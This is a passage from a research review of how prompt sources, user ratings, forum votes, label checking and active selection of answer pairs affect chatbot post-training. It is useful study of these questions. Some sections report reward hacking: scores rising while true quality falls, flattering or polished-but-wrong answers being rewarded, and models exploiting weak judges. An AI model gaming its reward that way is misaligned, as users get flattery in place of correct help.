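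Two of the comparisons held both the answering model and the number of examples fixed. With 49,052 examples answered by Llama-3.1-405B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on real prompts and 5.61 after training on Magpie. With 200,000 examples answered by Google's Gemma-2-27B, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Ma and colleagues matched the sizes by keeping the real-prompt examples that a model had rated highest, which may have given the real prompts some advantage, though probably a small one, since training on the full Gemma set gave a score of 6.40.

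Replacing the answers raised the score by more than 2.5 points, about four times the advantage of real prompts over generated ones. The same Llama model scored 4.10 when it trained on the answers already in the log, 4.15 when a model picked the best available answer to each prompt, and 6.82 when it trained on new answers from Llama-3.1-405B.

Old answers also reflect the behavior of the models that wrote them. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined 500 WildChat conversations that took no side on a contested topic and found that 62% were refusals, inherited from GPT-3.5, and 38% gave a balanced answer. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts again. Their training mix beat the SFT mix of Tülu 3 with 40% as many examples, but the two mixes differed in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the prompts.

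Of the four base models that Ma and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, scored lower after training on real prompts (6.49) than after training on a version of Magpie that included follow-up turns (6.85). Training on real prompts gave a higher score on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation (7.50 versus 7.16) but a lower score on the second (5.39 versus 6.50). This fits the explanation that real prompts did worse overall because the researchers had removed follow-up turns from the log.

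In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, using feedback from users' complaints raised MT-Bench scores by about half a point, close to the 0.6 to 0.7 points gained from real prompts here. It lowered scores on WildBench, where nobody has run the prompt comparison. Since prompts that had drawn complaints were no better for training than random ones, a developer may get most of the value of real prompts without knowing how users reacted to the answers.

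It is less clear that a very large private collection would beat a public one. The small Llama model's score rose from 6.20 on 49,052 real prompts to 6.54 on 300,000 and 6.82 on the full set when the answers came from Llama-3.1-405B, but with answers from Gemma it did not rise between 200,000 prompts and the full set. A developer also may not need users in every language. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the English prompts into Japanese and had Gemma answer them. Four of five models trained on the result beat their developers' own versions on a Japanese form of MT-Bench. The study did not test prompts from Japanese users, which might have done better.

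Generated prompts may also improve. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which two versions of a small Qwen model played users who wanted help with writing. The base version, which had no post-training, matched real users' behaviour more closely than the post-trained version on all three measures. Magpie gets its prompts from post-trained models, so the choice of generator may explain part of its disadvantage. The test covered only one pair of models and one kind of task.

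### An experiment with Chatbot Arena data

Developers who enter models on Chatbot Arena see the prompts that visitors send to those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tried to estimate what that access is worth. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at Cohere's research arm. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models to the leaderboard.

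The researchers fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters three times, each time on about 166,000 examples. They drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from a private Cohere mix of instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. They compared each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the responses. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

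| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Relative gain | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 112% is the rise in win rate divided by the starting win rate: (49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 = 1.123. The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, 19.2 of them with the first 30% of Arena data. The relative gain is so high partly because the first model was weak. If its win rate had started at 45%, the same rise would be a relative gain of 59%.

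The paper describes the training data only as samples from Arena battles, and neither the main text nor the appendices state which models wrote the answers. This is a serious gap, given how much the source of the answers mattered in the experiments with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many Arena battles involve the strongest proprietary models. If the training set included their answers, the small model was learning by distillation, and its score could have risen even if the prompts were no better than others. The experiment also had no version trained on chat data from elsewhere, such as WildChat, so some of the gain may come from replacing mathematics, code and multilingual tasks with ordinary conversation.

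### Repeated prompts and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that one reason Arena data could help is that prompts repeat. Cohere received 197,217 single-message conversations through the site between November 2024 and April 2025, and removing duplicates within each month cut the total by about a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. The figure was 9% when the researchers also counted prompts with nearly the same meaning, which they measured with an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers for comparison.

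Repetition at that rate can't explain the whole result. If 9% of the test prompts had appeared in training, and the model went from losing all of those comparisons to winning them all, its win rate would rise by 9 points, about a third of the observed gain. A training set covering many months could overlap more with the test, and the paper reports no search for copies of Arena-Hard prompts in the training data. Still, most of the improvement probably came from the general style of the conversations or from better answers.

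Prompts also go out of date. The share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and prompts about mathematics and coding became more common. A company with current logs can follow such changes as they happen, while a developer who relies on a public release sees them months later.

Access to the Arena's prompts was unequal. The researchers estimated from each company's share of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. The site showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Developers could also collect more prompts by entering several unreleased models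 at once. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one such model to 19.4% with three. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so this disagreement is mostly about labels. LMArena's other replies explain the inequality but do not reduce it. It said that any developer may test as many models as the site has room for, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

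Its objection to the 112% figure is stronger. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge, so no human voters compared the three Cohere models. The paper had defended the benchmark by citing a 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings, but a benchmark can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the finding and presented it as evidence that access to more data makes overfitting to the Arena possible.

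### A better assistant or a better test score

The Arena-Hard score may have risen because the model became better at what people want from a chatbot, or because it adapted to one website's visitors and one judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* favours the second explanation because MMLU scores did not improve. This is weak evidence, since a model can write much more useful answers without knowing more facts. A test on requests from a different group of users, with people as judges, would have distinguished between the two explanations far better.

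Ma and colleagues' work gives some support to the first reading. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same website in its early days, and its prompts improved results on MT-Bench, whose questions do not come from the site's visitors. This evidence is limited because the group behind the site also created MT-Bench, and a GPT-4 model judged the answers. Arena's visitors are also unusual. One release of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer, and the site's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt excludes most long documents. A model fitted closely to these visitors could work poorly for a law firm or a school.

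The distinction matters less for a company that trains on its own logs, because the people who wrote the prompts are the people the model will serve. A close fit to their requests is mostly what the company wants, and neither Arena data nor WildChat can provide that fit for another company's product. This is probably the best argument that private prompts have a value of their own, but no published experiment has compared a company's private prompts with public ones while keeping the answers the same.

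Fitting a model closely to users' requests can also leave it unprepared for rare ones. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained any, and they suggested having people write prompts designed to make the model fail. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions in most cases, because the contractors who judged answers for training had prioritized helpfulness. Training on real prompts prevented neither problem, and both concern honesty and safety more than user satisfaction.

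Adding prompts on a subject does not reliably improve a model's performance on that subject either. *Olmo 3* (2025), which limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts in its preference data, found that including more coding prompts lowered the model's scores on coding tests. The contrast between the paired answers was not always most useful for training in the subjects with the most prompts.

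## Scaling studies of preference data and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used at most a few hundred thousand examples. A company with a popular chatbot can collect far more ratings, so the value of its private data depends partly on how much a developer gains from ten or a hundred times more preference data. Scaling studies estimate this by training reward models on increasingly large datasets and fitting a curve to the results. Most of the published curves rise slowly, and in the most detailed comparison, improving the labels helped more than adding more of them.

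### Accuracy and the number of comparisons

An early estimate comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid crowdworkers to chat with the company's models and choose the better of two answers at each turn. They trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on these choices and measured how often each one picked the same answer as the crowdworker. For the data on helpfulness, they fitted this formula:

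accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P / 10^11) + 0.015·log(D / (8×10^4))

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the accuracy is 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper log(64) is about 4.2, so it is the natural logarithm.

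Going from 80,000 comparisons to 8 million therefore adds 0.015 × log(100), or about 6.9 percentage points, and brings accuracy to about 79%. Doubling the data adds 1 point. Ten times the data adds 3.5 points, while ten times the parameters adds only 1.6.

These figures are mainly of historical interest. Bai and colleagues had about 96,000 comparisons on helpfulness, so 8 million is an extrapolation to more than 80 times their data. The formula also has no upper limit, though there must be one because people disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The trend was less regular when the training data also covered harmlessness, and the researchers found no simple trend on a separate set of preferences about summaries.

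The reward models were also less accurate when both answers were good. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to such answers being hard to tell apart and partly to a shortage of excellent answers in the data. As language models improve, more of the comparisons that matter are between two good answers, and old ratings contain few of these comparisons. A developer who can keep collecting new ratings, from users or paid annotators, therefore has some advantage.

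### Overoptimization

Reward hacking limits how far a developer can usefully train against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures a form of it called overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers rises and then falls.

Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers simulated the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

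The amount of optimization is d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers, so it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The improvement in the gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

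Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α mainly determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented values), the gold score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, with an improvement of 1.0. Picking the best of 60,000 answers would raise d to about 3.16 and shrink the improvement to 0.66, even though the reward model would score the chosen answer higher.

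DPO also suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them.

More preference data reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' simulation and raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data made no difference. The penalty for drifting from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though this may depend on the settings.

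Bai and colleagues had seen something similar with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained language models against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. Crowdworkers comparing successive versions of Anthropic's model also saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of this gap arose because the stored prompts used to score the model differed from crowdworkers' conversations with it. A company that scores its models on current user requests should have less of this problem.

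Collecting new labels during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing training into k rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by β·d·log(k), so ten rounds would add about 2.3 times β·d. They did not test this prediction, but it supports collecting labels throughout training, whether or not they come from users.

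Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation also leaves out human error in labeling. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, but a real person may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. More labels from people make the reward model better at predicting what people choose, including when they choose badly. If users reward flattery, training on a hundred times more ratings will make the reward model give flattering answers high scores more reliably.

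### A law for the return on more data

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat formula for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to:

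√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. With little optimization, K is smaller, so extra data does not help. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization does not help, or does harm. A developer should therefore let K grow in step with log M. In best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from at most about ten times as many answers.

The argument behind the formula treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws lies about √(2·log m) standard deviations above the average when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others, so no method of using the labels can have an expected result better than the best of those 2M draws. Very good answers are rare, so finding a much better one takes a huge number of additional draws.

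Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public release of Chatbot Arena data and used a small Qwen model to generate 600 answers to each. The gold model labelled the resulting 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. To test each reward model, they used it to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

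The predicted square-root-logarithmic curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes between the two. A curve proportional to √M explained 80.3% and a straight line explained 57.1%, which rules out much faster growth. The predicted curve had a clearer lead with the larger reward models.

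Under this law, each tenfold increase in data brings slightly less improvement than the one before. The first 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would raise it to 4.15, which is only about three-fifths as much improvement. A company with 30 million ratings would still have an advantage over a competitor with 300,000, but one far smaller than hundredfold. This assumes that the law holds well beyond the range of data used to fit it.

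The theory also accounts for relevance through a number p, the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another. The upper limit depends on the product of p and M, so if private ratings were ten times as relevant as public ones, they would be worth about ten times as many public ratings. The logarithm shrinks that advantage too. This result comes from a very simplified model, and the experiment did not vary relevance.

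Another version of the experiment randomly changed about a third of the labels, and the curve kept its shape. This is encouraging for user ratings, which are often careless. But a preference for long or flattering answers, if most users share it, does not cancel out in a large dataset the way random mistakes do.

The experiment also added data by adding prompts, so variety grew along with volume. The benefit of more distinct users in WildReward suggests that variety alone can help. A company that collected more ratings on the same few kinds of request might gain less than the curve predicts.

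Aouad and colleagues selected answers from a fixed pool and did not train a language model. Earlier work that did train one found that returns diminished even faster. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI collected more than 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and tested the model as training went on. Its scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off. The reward kept rising, so the model was still getting better at earning reward after its task scores had mostly stopped improving.

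Larger language models also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter language model to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are part of the reason. If so, the finding matters most for tasks whose answers can't be checked.

Hou and colleagues saw larger gains from adding data to the reward model. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question, and results improved almost linearly as the number of questions grew eightfold. They recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good ones for reinforcement learning. If the same holds for ordinary conversation, a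 large private log would be useful mainly for the variety of its requests. However, the experiment covered only mathematics, and its labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not whether anyone liked it.

### Fifteen million public votes

A developer without users can find human preferences on public forums, where readers vote on answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba and Fudan University, tested how well such votes train reward models. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, produced a better reward model than votes from Reddit or Quora. The Stack Exchange model agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena 62.8% of the time. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board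 agreed 62.9% of the time, so some of what forum voters value carries over to other subjects.

The main experiment used about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues divided their tests into three groups:

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer with a factual error | Steady improvement at every model size |
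| Objective | Recognizing correct mathematics or code | Steady improvement at 72 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, none at 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 prefer | Early levelling off, sometimes followed by a decline |

The subjective tests, which are the closest to user satisfaction, included votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and labels from GPT-4. After an early point, more forum votes did not improve predictions of any of these. The 72-billion-parameter model also did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model.

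Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to style. Early in training, their reward models relied heavily on length. They were right about 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group rose slowly as training continued. The reward model was learning to score answers on more than their length, while Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 still tended to favour certain styles. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests. Adding more votes still brought no improvement, and the researchers do not settle why.

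The same split appeared when the reward models chose the best of 256 answers from a language model. Scores on AlpacaEval, where the judge tends to favour long answers, peaked after 600,000 training pairs for the largest reward model. Scores on Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on other preference data. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on three public preference datasets, with and without the 15 million votes as a first step. The table gives its accuracy in predicting Chatbot Arena votes, adjusted for style.

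| Preference dataset | Approximate size | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The forum votes helped most when the other dataset was small. The 800,000 pairs alone did better than either smaller dataset combined with 15 million votes. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, but the comparison suggests that a preference about a chatbot's answers is far more useful than a vote on a forum post.

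Wang and colleagues also tested the forum votes in Alibaba's own training process. They trained two reward models on the company's in-house preference data, one of which had first been trained on the votes, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Starting with the votes raised scores on all five internal tests, by 7.9 points for code, 5.0 for following instructions, 4.6 for creative writing, 2.3 for mathematics and 1.1 for open questions. The AlpacaEval score rose only from 90.9 to 91.0.

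Alibaba therefore gained from public votes even though it already had in-house data. The experiment never used the votes alone, so it cannot show whether they could replace the in-house data. Wang and colleagues expect progress on subjective tasks to depend more on better annotation methods than on more forum data.

### Better labels or more labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has the most direct evidence on label quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. A small team of annotators first verified pairs under a strict protocol, and language models then labelled similar pairs using the human decisions as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers collected more data like the cases the current reward model got wrong. Reward models trained on the results then filtered tens of millions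 of further pairs without human help.

The team also trained reward models on the same growing pool of data with different amounts of checking, and averaged each model's scores over several reward-model benchmarks.

| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After one round | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
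| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Human guidance, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

A single round with human guidance and corrected labels improved the reward model more than eight rounds of adding unchecked data did. In an early version of the project, adding another 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve the starting model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

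This seems to conflict with the slow but steady growth that Aouad and colleagues found. The labels probably explain the difference. One gold model supplied all the labels in their experiment, so every additional comparison reflected the same preferences, even with noise added. The Skywork pool combined dozens of datasets with different standards and many wrong labels. A company's ratings come from many users with different tastes, so in this respect they may be more like the Skywork pool.

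A smaller experiment in the same paper is especially relevant to user feedback. Checking by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had a description of the task and of what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included using search engines and running code. A user who clicks on one of two answers is in much the same position as the first group of annotators, except that the user knows what they wanted. That knowledge could make the user's choice more valuable on matters of taste, but it does not help much with checking facts.

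Careful labels were also fairly cheap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels for less than $100,000, excluding computing and the unpaid work of some of the researchers. A developer without users can afford that. But the approach depends on a large pool of public pairs to check, and those pairs are weak evidence of what one company's customers ask for.

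The Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 raw user votes from Chatbot Arena was the best at predicting human preferences, scoring 69.4% on a test that also consists of Arena votes. It averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, against 69.4 for the best dataset, a mix that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for one of its OLMo 2 models. The Arena model was particularly bad at ignoring style, scoring 58.4 on RM-Bench against 71.4 for the OLMo 2 mix.

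So votes from a site's visitors were best for predicting what those visitors would choose, but were a poor guide to which answers were correct. Private ratings may well have the same strengths and weaknesses. But checked data could be competitive even for predicting votes. The final 8-billion-parameter Skywork models scored 70.6% and 77.3% on that test, depending on the base model.

### From reward models to trained models

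Most of these curves show how well a reward model ranks answers. Developers care about the language model it helps train, and better ranking may not produce a better language model. As the best scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests did not consistently improve. The Skywork team also used four reward models to train two language models and averaged the results on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench.

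| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B after training | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

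Two of the reward models had nearly the same score on RewardBench, 93.1 and 93.4. Training with the first made Llama worse than it was after SFT, while training with the second improved it by 5 points. The average over seven benchmarks ranked the four reward models correctly, but four is a small sample. The first reward model also improved Qwen by almost 6 points while harming Llama, so even a good measure of a reward model would not fully predict its effect in training. The trained models' scores also came from model judges.

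The evidence on honesty and safety is thinner. In Anthropic's tests, the reward models made their most confident mistakes when they scored a polished answer with subtle errors above an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues had told crowdworkers to reward honesty, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. More comparisons from the same people would not have fixed that. In *WorldPM*, first training the largest model on 15 million votes had no consistent effect on its safety scores, raising some by a point or two and lowering others.

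None of these studies measures how performance improves with more ratings from users of a deployed chatbot. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used simulated preferences, Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers, and Wang and colleagues forum votes. Performance could improve more slowly with real users' ratings, because users rarely check facts before they click and they disagree with one another. It could also keep improving for longer, because new users make requests that earlier data didn't cover. Only a company with a large store of these ratings can measure this, by training reward models on 1%, 10% and 100% of them and testing the resulting language models.

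## Methods that need fewer human labels

The scaling studies mostly used preference data without selecting the most informative comparisons. Many comparisons teach a reward model very little, because it could already predict the result or because the two answers are nearly the same. Developers may need far fewer comparisons if they ask only for informative ones, an approach called active learning. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. They selected which pairs to ask about and also trained on newer answers.

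### Offline, periodic and online training

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had been through SFT but not RLHF. Each method collected choices between two answers in batches of 64 prompts.

In offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the answers that people choose between. The developer collects all the choices, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The choices become outdated as the language model changes, because they cover only the starting model's answers.

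Periodic RLHF repeats this process at intervals. After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the researchers retrained both models from their starting points on all the choices so far. The new language model then wrote the next set of answers. Shorter intervals give better results but require more retraining.

Online RLHF avoids periodic retraining by making small updates to the reward model and the language model after every batch. By the time the periodic method had retrained once, the online method had updated its language model 400 times. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the developer picks two at random and asks for a choice between them.

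Online training had a known weakness, which is that performance collapses after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number ε added to the training signal for each answer:

signal for A = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the signals are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Adding a nudge ε of 0.01 (an invented value) to both changes them to +0.21 and −0.19. One plausible reason the nudge helps is that making an answer less likely does not determine what replaces it, so the model can drift toward text that nobody has compared. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse also avoided the problem, but gave worse results.

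*Humanline* (2025) reports that recent studies agree online training can get better results than offline training, though it needs more computing and time and is less stable. Some of the advantage may come from the reward model. Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without one, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate preference model was critical to the gap between the two approaches. An offline method that used such a model narrowed the gap with much less computing. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit without collecting new human choices.

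*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online training is also limited to answers the model writes. If a model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 candidates has about a 1.6% chance of including one.

### Choosing an informative pair

The fourth method, information-directed exploration, adds a way to select which pair of answers to ask about. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network estimates the probability that one answer will be preferred to the other. The networks start from different random weights, so their estimates tend to differ when the choices collected so far don't establish which answer is preferred. For each prompt, the developer asks about the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.

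If half of the 100 networks give answer A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. A person's choice would show which half was closer. If all 100 networks give A a 50% chance, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The networks all predict that people would be split, so another choice would add little information.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

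### What the tenfold saving measures

In experiments, offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 choices to reach the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in data efficiency from earlier work, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two to five times.

They also predict that 1 million choices with their method would match 1 billion offline, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the win rate w after n choices:

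w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between methods. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the available data. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, but several scaling studies found that gains level off. The tenfold saving is much better supported than the thousandfold one.

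Even the tenfold saving was measured without human judges. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored the two answers. The simulation then chose between them at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Asghari and colleagues argue that this judge's preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people, because it is much larger than the Gemma model. But the judge has one fixed set of preferences, while people disagree with one another. Its random errors also follow the same formula that the reward model in training assumes, and people's mistakes follow no such formula.

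The same simulated judge also measured the win rates, so the language model's score would have risen even if it had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this risk. Small models trained online with a weak judge reached win rates above 90%, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, with no separate test of honesty or safety.

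The prompts, including those used for testing, came from an internal repository that Google routinely uses for post-training. The researchers do not state whether users wrote them. Every choice used a new prompt, so 20,000 choices required at least 20,000 prompts. A developer using this method needs fewer labels but must still find prompts that represent what users will ask.

### Disagreement about which pairs are best

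*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine ways of selecting pairs of answers. Thirty open models answered about 60,000 public prompts, and a large language model judged the answers. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains in points for five of the methods.

| Pairs selected | Average gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
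| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be good (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 selected pairs, to match the results from the original full dataset.

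InfoMax is the closest of these methods to the one Asghari and colleagues used at Google DeepMind, yet it did worse than random selection after DPO. This is probably because DPO trains the language model directly on the selected pairs, and it can learn little from two similar answers. Asghari and colleagues instead used uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trained the language model partly on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs for training reward models. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, got their best results on small budgets from a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records.

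Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection. Their method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, it raised win rates no more than random selection did, even with GPT-5 as the judge, and each round took about 20 times as long. All of the candidate answers came from the model in training, so there were probably few large gaps to find, whereas Melikidze and colleagues had answers from 30 models of very different strengths. Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. Random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by almost 10 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while active selection had almost no effect on accuracy.

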